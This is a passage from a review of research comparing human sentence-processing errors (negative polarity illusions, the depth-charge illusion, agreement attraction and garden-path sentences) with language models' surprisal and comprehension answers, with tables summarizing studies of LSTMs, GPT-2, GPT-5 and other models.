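The evidence for similarity is weaker than the correlation suggests. Seven pairs are too few for a formal test, and Zhang and Gibson did not run one. The four strongest effects in the table all involve "few", so something about that word other than its resemblance to "many" or "most" might make the sentences more acceptable. Every experiment also included the classic sentence with "the" and "no". In three of the six experiments, people rated it reliably below the version without negation, although occasional swaps should raise its rating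 or leave it unchanged.

Even so, none of the leading explanations is that people accept "ever" just because a negation came earlier. Parker and Phillips propose that the reader has not finished storing the sentence's structure, while Zhang and Gibson propose that the reader applies the right rule to a misremembered sentence. People may still read carelessly when rushed, but to explain these errors, a careless rule would have to be specific to words like "no" and "few" and stop working after a delay.

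### The depth-charge illusion

A shortcut explanation is easier to defend for "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Paape describes three explanations. In the first, people process the sentence shallowly, assuming that "no" cancels "ignored" without working out what "too trivial to be ignored" means, and arrive at sensible advice. In the second, they infer that the writer meant something like "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored". In the third, English speakers have learned "No X is too Y to Z" as a fixed expression whose meaning does not follow from its parts, so using it that way is not a mistake by the standard of their own English.

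Human data have not distinguished between these three explanations, which all predict that the illusion will be stronger when the mistaken meaning is more plausible and that people will find the sentence easier than one with an obvious error. The third explanation best fits the illusion's persistence, because pointing out the literal meaning would not change an expression people have already learned. Shallow processing is still a serious candidate here, although it is not one for attraction. Paape uses language models to question the need for the second explanation.

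### More than one process in the same person

The explanations may also be true of the same reader at different times. After reading "The mother gave the candle the daughter", most people would say that the daughter received the candle. Some will have noticed the odd word order and corrected it, while others will have missed it. In *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, Paape (2024) proposes that both happen within individuals, and that conscious inference about errors competes with good-enough processing.

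A human error rate may be an average of quite different processes, which complicates any comparison with a model. Suppose a reader skims one sentence in four and gets all of those wrong, then makes errors on 20% of the rest. The overall error rate is 40% (25% + 0.2 × 75%). Another reader might never skim but have a 40% chance of failing to repair each sentence. A model that erred 40% of the time would match both readers equally well, though only the first takes a shortcut. Confidence ratings and reading times for individual answers could help tell the two readers apart, since someone who skims should be quick and confident when wrong, while someone who struggles with a repair should slow down first.

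## Agreement attraction: how far models match people across constructions

People miss the agreement error in "The key to the cells were rusty". They also miss the one in "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly", where the plural noun is outside the verb's clause. A model that makes agreement errors for the same reason as people should match them in both constructions. According to von der Malsburg and Padó, earlier tests of transformers used only the first construction, and only the conditions in which people show attraction.

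### Six human experiments

Arehalli and Linzen had already tested a wider range of sentences. They ran the materials from six published human experiments through five LSTMs trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia and 1 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They also tested the smallest version of GPT-2.

| Finding in people | LSTMs | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | Yes | Yes |
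| Attraction is stronger from a prepositional phrase than from a relative clause | No | No |
| A noun closer in structure interferes more than one closer in words | Reversed | Yes |
| "The boy or the girls" gets more plural verbs than "the boys or the girl" | Yes, but weaker | Yes, but weaker |
| "The gang on the motorcycles" gets more plural verbs than "the gang near the motorcycles" | No | No |
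| "The waitress who sat near the girls" causes more attraction than "the waitress who sat the girls" | No | Yes |
| A noun outside a relative clause interferes with the verb inside it | Yes | Only with singular subjects |
| Attraction is stronger with a wrong verb than with a right one | Yes | No |

The LSTMs matched people least well on the effects of sentence structure. In openings like "The threat to the president of the company", making the last noun plural had a larger effect on errors than making the middle noun plural (0.79 against 0.29 on the statistical model's scale). People show the reverse pattern. An attractor also added about as many errors to the LSTMs' output in a relative clause as in a prepositional phrase.

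Some of the other failures provide little evidence about shortcuts. "The gang on the motorcycles" brings to mind several riders, while "the gang near the motorcycles" brings to mind a single group. Psycholinguists call this imagined number "notional number", and it affects whether people choose a singular or plural verb. But "gang" is grammatically singular in both phrases, so a system that strictly followed grammatical number would treat them alike, as the models did. Arehalli and Linzen suspect that networks trained only on text lack the knowledge of the physical world needed to make the distinction.

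Subjects joined by "or" are evidence against a nearest-noun rule in the models. On the usual analysis, the two nouns are equally close to the verb in the sentence's structure, and English has no settled rule for which noun the verb should agree with. A nearest-noun rule would always give a plural verb after "the boy or the girls" and a singular verb after "the boys or the girl". The models did favour the nearer noun, but much less than people do.

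### Changing the training

Arehalli and Linzen hoped that teaching the networks some grammar would make their errors more like people's. They trained five more LSTMs both to predict the next word and to label each word with a detailed grammatical category, which specifies what the word can combine with on either side. These networks chose the right label about 84% of the time, compared with 71% for always picking a word's most common label.

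The extra training was meant to improve the structural effects, but it made no difference to either test of structure. It did bring the networks closer to people in three other ways: it strengthened the imbalance between plural and singular attractors, strengthened the effect of word order in subjects with "or", and weakened attraction in grammatical sentences about the waitress.

A follow-up test suggests why. The researchers froze an LSTM that had learned only to predict words, then trained a simple classifier to read the grammatical labels from its internal state. The classifier was also right about 84% of the time. The network had therefore already learned from next-word prediction what the labels could teach it, yet the last noun still interfered most. A model can represent a good deal of grammar without using it to choose a verb the way people do.

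The choice of training text mattered more. LSTMs trained only on the *Wall Street Journal* showed stronger attraction from relative clauses than from prepositional phrases, the same reversal that Linzen and Leonard had found. They also showed no reliable difference between plural and singular attractors, while LSTMs trained only on Wikipedia did show one. The newspaper text contained 1,427 subjects with a relative clause, and a sample of the Wikipedia text contained 8,963, so the networks trained on the newspaper had far fewer examples to learn from. But the two collections differ in both size and style, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

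GPT-2 made far fewer errors than the LSTMs. In the comparison of prepositional phrases and relative clauses, its error rate ranged from 1.2% to 7.7%, whereas the LSTMs often chose the wrong verb more than half the time when there was an attractor. People's error rates stayed below 15%. GPT-2 also reproduced the effect of structural distance, with values of 0.41 for the noun closer in structure and 0.10 for the noun closer in words. GPT-2 differs from the LSTMs in design, size and training text, and these results don't show which of those differences is responsible.

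### An asymmetry that surprisal nearly guarantees

One of the LSTMs' successes is less impressive than it looks. Because people show no attraction when the verb agrees with its subject, Wagers and colleagues argued that people make errors when retrieving the subject, not when storing it. Arehalli and Linzen apply the same reasoning to their networks and conclude that some errors must arise when the network predicts the verb.

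This reasoning does not apply well to surprisal. Suppose all of a model's agreement errors come from storing the subject's number wrongly, and the only possible verbs are "is" and "are". The model stores "key" as plural with a probability of 0.4% after "The key to the cabinet" and 3% after "The key to the cabinets". The probability of "are" then rises from 0.4% to 3%, which lowers its surprisal by 2.9 bits. The probability of "is" falls from 99.6% to 97%, which raises its surprisal by only 0.04 bits.

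Any model that strongly prefers the correct verb will show more attraction in ungrammatical sentences than in grammatical ones, whatever causes its errors. A human reader, however, either stores the subject as plural or does not on each occasion, so average reading times would show attraction in both kinds of sentence. When a model's surprisal shows no attraction in grammatical sentences, the match with people is therefore weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

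### Eleven transformers in two constructions

The most thorough test so far is by von der Malsburg and Padó, who ran eleven transformers with between about 124 million and 4 billion parameters. The models belong to the GPT, GPT-2, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma-3 families, and the last three families are multilingual. The researchers used materials for which Wagers and colleagues had published human reading times, in two constructions:

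- The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed... (prepositional phrase)
- The marines who the officer want to promote... (object relative clause)

The study used 24 sets of sentences of the first kind and 48 of the second, with eight versions in each set. In the second construction, "officer" is the subject of "want", and "marines" is the attractor. The table gives the average change in the verb's surprisal when the attractor differed in number from the subject, calculated from the study's regression estimates. A negative number means the verb became more probable.

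| Subject and verb | Prepositional phrase | Relative clause | People, in both constructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, right verb | −0.1 bits | +0.1 bits | No reliable effect |
| Singular subject, wrong verb | −2.4 bits | −0.9 bits | Faster reading |
| Plural subject, right verb | 0.0 bits | −0.8 bits | No reliable effect |
| Plural subject, wrong verb | −0.4 bits | −0.5 bits | No reliable effect |

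The models came close to the human pattern with prepositional phrases. All eleven showed attraction when the subject was singular and the verb was incorrectly plural. A 2.4-bit drop in surprisal means that "were" became about five times as probable (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3) when "poster" was changed to "posters".

Nine of the eleven models also showed some attraction when the subject was plural and the verb was wrong, a condition where Wagers and colleagues found none. This difference may not be a fault in the models. The effect is small, making the wrong verb about 30% more probable on average, and researchers have seldom tested this condition in people, though two studies of speech did find such an effect.

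The match did not hold in the relative clauses, where no model reproduced the whole human pattern and the three XGLM models did not show even the standard attraction effect. When the subject was singular and the verb agreed with it, the verb's surprisal was lower after a mismatching noun in some models, higher in others, and no different in the rest.

The strangest result came from grammatical sentences with plural subjects. In ten of the eleven models, "want" was more probable in "The marine who the officers want" than in "The marines who the officers want". Under theories of attraction, a singular "marine" could make the plural verb harder to process or have no effect, but none predicts that it will make the verb easier. von der Malsburg and Padó describe the relative-clause results as "chaotic" and conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement.

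### Is the strange effect about agreement?

The study's own figures suggest that this effect has little to do with verb number. With a plural subject, a singular "marine" lowered the surprisal of both "want" and "wants" by amounts that did not reliably differ, whereas interference with agreement should lower surprisal for one form and raise it for the other.

The effect is also too large to come from agreement. When both nouns were plural, the models on average made "want" about 156 times as probable as "wants". Even if "want" had taken all of the probability of "wants", its surprisal would have fallen by only about 0.01 bits, but it fell by 0.8. The number of the first noun must therefore have changed the total probability the models gave to the two forms of the verb.

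Comparing the two verb forms after the same opening removes that influence. The next table, again based on the regression estimates, shows the probability of the right form divided by that of the wrong one.

| Construction and subject | Both nouns have the same number | The other noun is an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, singular subject | 149 | 31 |
| Prepositional phrase, plural subject | 49 | 38 |
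| Relative clause, singular subject | 13 | 6 |
| Relative clause, plural subject | 156 | 187 |

The attractor weakens the models' preference mainly when the subject is singular, in both relative clauses and prepositional phrases. The small increase in the last row is not statistically reliable. On average, then, the human imbalance appears in the models' choice between the two forms but not in their raw surprisal.

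The strange effect is poor evidence of shortcuts, because it does not show the models using the wrong noun to decide the number of the verb. It is still a problem for surprisal as an account of reading. If reading time follows surprisal, it should follow all of the verb's surprisal, including the part unrelated to agreement. Averages also do not show that any particular model behaves like a person.

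The table also shows a frequency effect. In relative clauses, the eleven models' preference for the right verb form is much weaker with singular subjects, which take forms like "wants". The models seem to retain some of the early preference that Michaelov and Arnett found for the more common plural forms.

### The researchers' explanations

von der Malsburg and Padó consider several reasons for the difference between the constructions. The first is that the verbs in the relative clauses were harder to predict. The prepositional-phrase sentences used "was" and "were", and the right verb had an average surprisal of 5.5 bits, a probability of about 1 in 45. The relative clauses used verbs such as "want", with an average of 11.2 bits, or about 1 in 2,400. A model's estimates for such improbable words may be unreliable.

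They doubt this explanation because, if it were right, larger models should have come closer to people. Larger models assigned lower surprisal to the verbs in relative clauses overall, but size did not reliably affect attraction. The two Gemma-3 models, one of them the largest in the study, differed most from the human pattern, and the GPT models came closest to it. However, Gemma-3 differs from GPT in much more than size, and eleven models are too few to separate the possible causes.

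The human results are a better argument against this objection. People read the same two sets of verbs and showed attraction in the same condition with both. If unpredictable verbs disrupted the models, that would still be a difference between models and people.

The question remains open because the materials change the verb along with the construction. Sentences such as "The marines who the officer were promoting" could help answer it by putting an easy verb in the difficult construction. Arehalli and Linzen repeated their comparison of prepositional phrases and relative clauses with a wider range of verbs and got largely the same results. However, they used a different kind of relative clause and do not report this check for the eleven transformers.

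Another possibility is that multilingual models resemble English readers less than models trained mainly on English do. That would fit the results for Gemma-3 and GPT in relative clauses, but von der Malsburg and Padó found no such difference with prepositional phrases. They also suggest, more speculatively, that models and brains store and retrieve words so differently that similarities in simple constructions may not extend to complex ones. If the models instead copied attraction errors from their training text, that could explain why models in the same family had similar results.

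The models' surprisals agreed considerably with one another. In relative clauses, the correlation between two models' surprisals ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 within a family but fell as low as 0.68 across families. A result from GPT-2 alone, the usual choice in earlier work, therefore cannot be generalized to all transformers.

### Near and distant attractors

Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, varied how close the attractor was to the verb and kept the sentences about equally long:

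- The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs. (near)
- The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs. (distant)
- The writer who walks fast but rather clumsily climbs. (no attractor)

In the first two sentences, "journalists" is the object of "knows", so its place in the structure hardly changes. The researchers also used versions with the wrong verb, "climb", and with other combinations of singular and plural nouns. People saw a new word every 366 milliseconds and judged whether each sentence was correct.

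The study tested two models, GPT-Neo and a version of T5 with extra training in correcting grammar. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters built to resemble GPT-3, had to give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, while T5 judged whole sentences. Both performed close to chance when the attractor was near the verb and much better when it was distant. GPT-Neo did about as well with a distant attractor as with none.

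GPT-Neo was therefore not following the nearest noun, since "journalists" is the noun nearest the verb in both sentences, although "the most" separates them in the second. Zacharopoulos and colleagues propose that the models, and to some extent people, track how likely one word is to follow another. "Journalists climbs" is an unlikely pair for a reason that does not apply to "most climbs."

T5 was at chance only when the two nouns differed in number. It rarely rejected correct sentences, so most of its mistakes must have been incorrect sentences it accepted, such as "The writers who like the happy young editor cries". A system that checked only neighbouring words would also reject many correct sentences, so T5 behaved more as if a verb could agree with either noun.

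GPT-Neo's near-chance result is surprising because the smaller GPT-2 was wrong at most 7.7% of the time on Arehalli and Linzen's openings, which included "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", a phrase with the same structure as the near condition. But GPT-2 chose between "is" and "are", while GPT-Neo chose between forms like "climbs" and "climb" in odd sentences assembled from a fixed list of words. The difference in error rates gives some support to the idea that the choice of verb matters.

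The human results are less clear. In the main analysis, a mismatch between the nouns reliably increased errors only when the attractor was near. But people made about as many errors on mismatched sentences at either distance, and the difference came from matched sentences, which they judged more accurately when the attractor was near. Zacharopoulos and colleagues suggest that in "The writers who like the happy young editors cries", the odd pair "editors cries" helps people notice the error.

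That analysis covers 34 of the 54 participants. The researchers removed people who did no better than chance on the filler sentences or scored below 70% on the main task. With all 54 included, the effect of a mismatch near the verb was no longer significant (p = 0.39, compared with p < 0.001). Removing people who were guessing is reasonable, but the 70% threshold also ensures that the remaining people score better than a model at chance. The researchers report that overall error rates looked similar with everyone included, so the broad contrast between people and models probably holds, but the finer claims about how distance affects people are much less secure.

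### Nouns that could pass for subjects

The form of the attractor can help distinguish between the explanations even when its position stays the same. In German, the plural article "die" can introduce a subject, unlike "den". Speakers make more agreement errors after "Die Stellungnahme gegen die Demonstrationen" ("The position against the demonstrations") than after a similar phrase with "den". Cue-based retrieval explains this easily, because a noun that looks like a subject matches one more of the verb's cues.

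Turk and Neu found no such difference in a German GPT-2, where a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 0.60 bits with "die" and 0.66 bits with "den". The Russian model was more sensitive to form. Attractors lowered surprisal by 0.54 bits when their plural form could pass for a subject, but by only 0.04 bits when it could not.

The English result matches the human pattern but is harder to interpret. In "The statue in the elves' garden", making "garden" plural lowered the surprisal of the wrong, plural verb by 2.0 bits. Changing "elf's" to "elves'" in "The statue in the elf's gardens" lowered it by only 0.5 bits. People also make more errors with "gardens", which could be a subject, than with the possessive "elves'", which could not. But "gardens" is also next to the verb, so a model that favoured the nearest noun would show the same difference.

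### Which conditions separate the explanations

The conditions below can distinguish a nearest-noun rule from imperfect retrieval, unlike the standard sentence about the key and the cabinets. The retrieval column is based on the assumptions that plural marking acts as a cue but singular marking does not, and that a noun's position in the sentence structure affects how well it competes with the subject.

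| Comparison | Nearest-noun rule | Structure with imperfect retrieval | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular attractor instead of a plural one | Equally many errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Weaker effect in the eleven transformers on average |
| "The marines who the officer want" | "Marines" has no effect | "Marines" hides the error | It hides the error | It does in most of the eleven, but not in XGLM |
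| Middle noun or last noun plural | Last noun causes more errors | Middle noun causes more errors | Middle noun | Last noun in LSTMs, middle noun in GPT-2 |
| Near or distant attractor | Wrong verb at both distances | Some errors at both, perhaps more when near | Similar error rates when the nouns differ | Near chance when near, much better when distant |
| German "die" or "den" | No difference | More errors with "die" | More errors with "die" | No difference |

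The relative clauses are the clearest evidence against a strict nearest-noun rule, because "marines" affected most of the models. A rule triggered by any plural noun could still produce this result, as it could in people.

The middle-noun comparison would count against that cruder rule, but the models differ on it. GPT-2 matched people, while the LSTMs and the T5 models that Wilson and colleagues tested did not. The results for near and distant attractors fit neither column well, since a model that retrieved the subject imperfectly should not fall to chance merely because the wrong noun is next to the verb. A system that tracks the subject but gives a lot of weight to the word just before the verb would fit these results better.

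GPT-2 comes closest to the retrieval column, but the results come from different studies, which used different verbs and scoring methods. Researchers could test all eleven transformers on the middle-noun sentences and on the near and distant attractors, comparing the singular and plural verb forms after each opening, to see whether any one model follows the same column throughout.

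## Garden-path sentences: reading difficulty and misunderstanding

A garden-path sentence can slow readers down at the word that rules out their first interpretation, and it can leave them with a wrong idea of what happened. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in 2,000 people and found that more slowdown does not always come with more misunderstanding. People slowed down more in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" than in ones like "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", but they answered questions about the ambiguity slightly better after the first kind (44% correct, versus 37%).

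Researchers also test language models for the two effects separately, using surprisal for the slowdown and questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" for the misunderstanding.

### The size of the slowdown

Huang and colleagues' participants read one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next. The researchers wrote 24 sets of sentences, each with three kinds of garden path built around the same words. The table shows how much longer people spent on the word after "remained", where the effect was largest, than in an unambiguous version.

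| Garden-path sentence | Version without the ambiguity | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained... | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained... | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb remained... | 64 ms |

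To compare these times with surprisal, the researchers first used ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time. If surprisal explains all of the difficulty of garden-path sentences, the same rate should hold for them.

People took about 1.1 milliseconds longer to read a word for each unit of surprisal GPT-2 assigned to it, and about the same amount longer to read the next word. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) puts GPT-2's extra surprisal in one garden-path construction at about 4 bits, which at that rate predicts a slowdown of only a few milliseconds.

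The models therefore greatly underestimated the slowdowns. For the "fed" sentences, GPT-2 predicted 7.1 milliseconds and an LSTM predicted 6.6, both about a thirtieth of the slowdown measured in people. For the "found" sentences, the predictions were about a tenth of the measured slowdown. People clearly had the most difficulty with the "fed" sentences and the least with the "found" sentences, but the models' predictions for the three constructions overlapped and so did not reproduce this order.

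Huang and colleagues consider two explanations. People's expectations about the next word may differ from a model's, or people may do extra work unrelated to expectations, such as rebuilding the sentence after dropping the right reading too early. They think next-word prediction alone probably doesn't explain the reading difficulty. Neither explanation implies that the model uses a shortcut. A model that keeps both readings available has little to rebuild, so it could track the intended structure well and still show a small garden-path effect.

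### Training a model to show the human slowdown

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, tested the first explanation by trying to build a model whose predictions were closer to human expectations. They fine-tuned (further trained) three sizes of GPT-2 on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected.

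At each step, the procedure used words outside the difficult region to estimate how many milliseconds reading time increased per unit of surprisal. It used that rate to predict the reading times of all the words, then adjusted the model to reduce the errors. A penalty kept the rate close to its original value. Without the penalty, the models could reduce the errors simply by lowering surprisal on ordinary words, which raised the rate.

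The researchers repeated the training 23 times, each time holding out one sentence pair from each construction for testing. The training sets averaged about 1,645 words and shared neither the ambiguous verbs nor the words in the difficult region with the test sentences, so a model could not pass by memorising that people read "remained" slowly.

The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 captured on the held-out sentences, again measured at the word after the disambiguating one.

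| Construction | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained... | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained... | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained... | 15% | 73% |

After fine-tuning, the model's ranking of the constructions also matched the human ranking. Surprisal from this model and the two larger ones became a better predictor of reading times in three collections of ordinary text.

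The model's grammar scores barely changed. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 80% on BLiMP, a large set of minimal pairs covering many points of English grammar, where guessing would give 50%. But it became worse at predicting text. On one collection of stories, its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 53 to 80, or about 0.6 bits of extra surprisal per token.

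An error profile can therefore change greatly while measured grammatical knowledge stays almost the same. GPT-2 captured 7% of the slowdown in the "fed" sentences before fine-tuning and 73% after, but these figures are poor evidence that the original model lacked the grammatical structure of such sentences or that fine-tuning taught it.

However, BLiMP could miss a real change, because a model's surprisal at "remained" could become much higher without changing which sentence of a pair the model assigns a higher probability. Yoshida and colleagues leave the study of changes inside the models to future work.

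They also fine-tuned models on one construction and tested them on the others. After training on the "fed" sentences alone, the small model's predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for the "found" sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 for the "attacked" sentences. They take this as a sign that the model learned something general about garden paths. But the model predicted a slowdown of about 50 milliseconds for both constructions, while Huang and colleagues' readers slowed down more than twice as much on one as on the other.

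The model may have learned a surface pattern, such as assigning higher surprisal to a second verb when it follows "verb + the + noun" with no "that", "who was" or comma before it. "The girl hoped the lamb remained calm" would be a useful test because it fits the pattern but should not mislead people, since "hoped" cannot take "the lamb" as its object. A model that had learned only the pattern would still assign higher surprisal to "remained".

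### The relative clauses that resisted training

If fine-tuning could make GPT-2 reproduce any reading times, its success with garden paths would mean little. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tried the same method on a difficulty that many psycholinguists attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that they have to retrieve "the reporter" from further back in the first phrase. Surprisal tends to predict the opposite, because a reader who reaches "attacked" in the first phrase has already seen both nouns and expects a verb.

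Before fine-tuning, the models predicted faster reading at "attacked" in the harder phrase. Afterwards they predicted slower reading, but the largest GPT-2, which did best, captured only 22% of the human effect. Fine-tuning also made surprisal a worse predictor of ordinary reading times in most comparisons, and the small model's BLiMP accuracy fell to 78%.

This failure makes the garden-path result more convincing, but the two tests differed. The garden-path analysis included variables that let the surprisal of one word affect reading of the next. The researchers removed these variables for the relative clauses to isolate the difficulty at the verb. They also say that larger or more varied training data might overcome the limit.

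Yoshida and colleagues caution that their model shows only that surprisal could account for most of the slowdown, not that it does so in human readers. They worry that researchers who can train a model in any way they like can nearly always find one whose surprisal fits, so no reading-time data could count against the theory. One remedy they propose is to limit the training, for example to the amount of text a person might encounter.

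### Looking back at the sentence

Eye movements separate the effects of prediction and structural difficulty, which key presses combine. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (August 2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading Huang and colleagues' sentences. Readers saw the whole sentence and could go back to earlier words, which people cannot do when they press a key for each new word. The researchers compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisal values from models of several designs, with up to 12 billion parameters.

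The table gives the average effect of the three garden paths on the word after the disambiguating one. The last column shows the model prediction closest to the human result.

| Measure | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | 16 ms longer | 12 ms longer |
| How often the eyes moved back | 102% more often | 21% more often |
| Time before moving past the word, when the eyes moved back | 584 ms longer | 29 ms longer |

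When people kept reading, surprisal nearly explained the slowdown, except in the "fed" sentences, where the effect on this word was 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11. Surprisal fell far short of explaining the rereading. Timkey and colleagues calculate that even with a generous conversion rate, the two versions would have to differ by about 34 bits of surprisal to reach the low end of the human estimate. In the model that rate is based on, no word in the experiment had a surprisal above 25 bits.

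Changing the rate used to convert surprisal into reading time would not help. Timkey and colleagues compared disambiguating words in garden-path sentences with words in ordinary sentences that were equally surprising to GPT-2. When surprisal was 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. A formula that predicted reading time from surprisal alone would therefore be wrong for at least one type of sentence.

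Models with more parameters and more training data were better at predicting text but matched human readers less well, because they predicted smaller garden-path effects. Changing the number of readings of a sentence that a model could track at once, from one to 1,000, made no difference. This counts against the idea that models predict smaller effects than people show simply because they keep more readings open.

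Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction explains routine reading, but that a separate difficulty arises when readers fail to fit a word into the sentence. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) also considers more than the surprisal of individual words, examining how much readers have to revise their beliefs about the sentence's structure.

These results suggest another explanation of what Yoshida and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned, but they do not refute that work, because those models were not among the 409. Key-press times probably include the time people spend repairing their interpretation of the sentence. A model trained to match those times may have learned to assign low probability to words where people need extra time for repair, without doing any repair itself.

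### Wrong answers afterwards

A model can be only slightly surprised by "remained" and still misunderstand the sentence. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models the kind of question that Christianson and colleagues had used, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". They varied the sentences to find out what causes the mistake:

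- In "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", the order of the clauses removes the garden path.
- In "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", the garden path remains, but a child is an unlikely thing to hunt.
- In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the first verb makes complete sense without an object, like "dressed" in Christianson and colleagues' sentence about Anna and the baby.

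People answered 37.0% of these questions correctly across all versions, compared with 95.4% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" All three factors affected their answers, but plausibility mattered more than sentence structure. With plausible objects such as the deer, removing the garden path did not reliably improve accuracy (p = 0.065).

The models mostly responded to the same changes as people, and in the same direction. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. Within each family, larger models matched people more closely on which individual questions were hard. Amouyal and colleagues were surprised that the models struggled at all, since the models have access to the whole sentence when they answer.

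In October 2025, Amouyal and colleagues also published a study that tested 31 models on seven sentence structures. Its results for nested clauses and the depth-charge illusion appear above. GPT-5, on its low reasoning setting, answered 93.7% of the questions correctly on the three structures without garden paths but 46.8% on the four with them. The table shows the garden-path sentences. The control sentences were "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", "The policeman saw that the lights were off", "The complex housed married soldiers" and "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime".

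| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5 on the control, low reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 18.5% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
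| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7% | 65% | 98% | 94% |

### Misreading, bias or common sense

The correct answer to every question in the table is "no". A model that always answered "yes" would score zero and seem to misread every garden-path sentence, so the scores alone do not establish that a model misread anything.

GPT-5 correctly answered every question like the one about the banker and the barber. The right answer to those questions is also "no", so the model does not have a general bias towards "yes".

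Some small models, such as Google's Gemma-1B, show a different pattern. Gemma-1B scored between 36% and 44% on all five structures where the right answer was "no", with or without the difficult wording. It scored 65% on depth-charge sentences and 58% on their controls, where the right answer was "yes". A model that answered "yes" about 60% of the time, regardless of the sentence, would get nearly the same scores.

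Meta's Llama-11B-Instruct averaged 65.7% on the garden paths, well above GPT-5 on low reasoning, but scored only 33% on the depth-charge sentences and 34% on their controls. A bias towards answering "no" may explain both the high score and the low ones, although common sense about head injuries would also lead it to answer "no" on the depth-charge sentences and controls.

Common sense is a bigger problem for the questions about hunting, because models, like Christianson and colleagues' readers, may guess that the man was hunting the deer. In their earlier study, Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", but they count "no" as correct, as previous experiments had. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the control about the man and the deer than on the garden path, so the garden path cannot explain most of its wrong answers. People scored 19.1% on the control,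 only a little better than on the garden path.

The question about the policeman has a similar flaw, because someone who sees that the lights are off has, in an ordinary sense, seen the lights. GPT-5 got only 53% of these questions right even when "that" removed the ambiguity.

The other two constructions are better evidence. GPT-5 almost never misread the chef as having hired someone when the sentence included "which was", but it made that mistake about a third of the time without those words. This also shows that GPT-5 wasn't simply treating the noun before a verb as the one acting, since "chef" comes before "hired" in both versions. GPT-5 could still have used a rule that accounts for "was", or it could have failed to correct a first misreading.

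Across the four constructions, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% accuracy on the garden-path sentences and about 65% on the controls. Removing the garden path therefore recovered only about 18 of the 53 points by which the model fell short of a perfect score. Judging by the 46.8% alone would greatly overstate how often the misleading structure caused the mistake.

Verbs like "wash" and "dress" avoid much of this difficulty. In the earlier study, removing the garden path helped people more with these verbs than with verbs like "hunt", and the same was true of many models. It would also help to add questions whose right answer is "yes", such as "Did someone hire the chef?" after the sentence about the chef. A model biased towards "yes" would get this question right and the original one wrong, while a model that had misread the sentence would tend to get both wrong.

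### Tests without a yes-or-no question

Amouyal and colleagues also asked models to split each sentence into two. The right result for the hunting sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A model that put the deer in the same sentence as "hunted" had misread it. Nearly all the models scored above 90% when there was no garden path and did worse when there was one. The more probability a model gave to the right answer to the yes-or-no question, the more likely it was to split the sentence correctly.

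A bias towards "yes" cannot cause these errors. The controls may have been too easy, though, because "while" separates the two clauses in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". A model could split that sentence at "while" without working out its structure, but the garden-path version has no word marking the boundary.

The researchers then gave the sentences to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. For "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew the boy washing the dog. When the clauses were reversed, it drew the scene correctly. Across the full set, it drew the misreading more often for garden paths than for controls, and more often when the object was plausible. This is further evidence that the questions alone did not cause the effect, although an image generator may interpret text quite differently from a chat model.

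More recent work also suggests that a rejected reading can persist. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (October 2026) reports traces of rejected readings in publicly available models, much like the lingering misreadings that Christianson and colleagues found in people.

### What reasoning changes

On its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 averaged about 88.5% on the garden paths, up from 46.8%. The largest gain, 55 points, came on the sentences about hunting and similar activities, where the garden path had made no clear difference at the low setting. Extra reasoning may therefore have changed how GPT-5 interpreted the question as well as the sentence. A model that considers only what the sentence strictly states will answer "no" even if the man was probably hunting the deer.

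The gains on the other constructions are harder to explain this way. The 29-point gain on sentences like the one about the chef brought GPT-5's score close to its score on the controls, which suggests the model recovered the structure it had missed.

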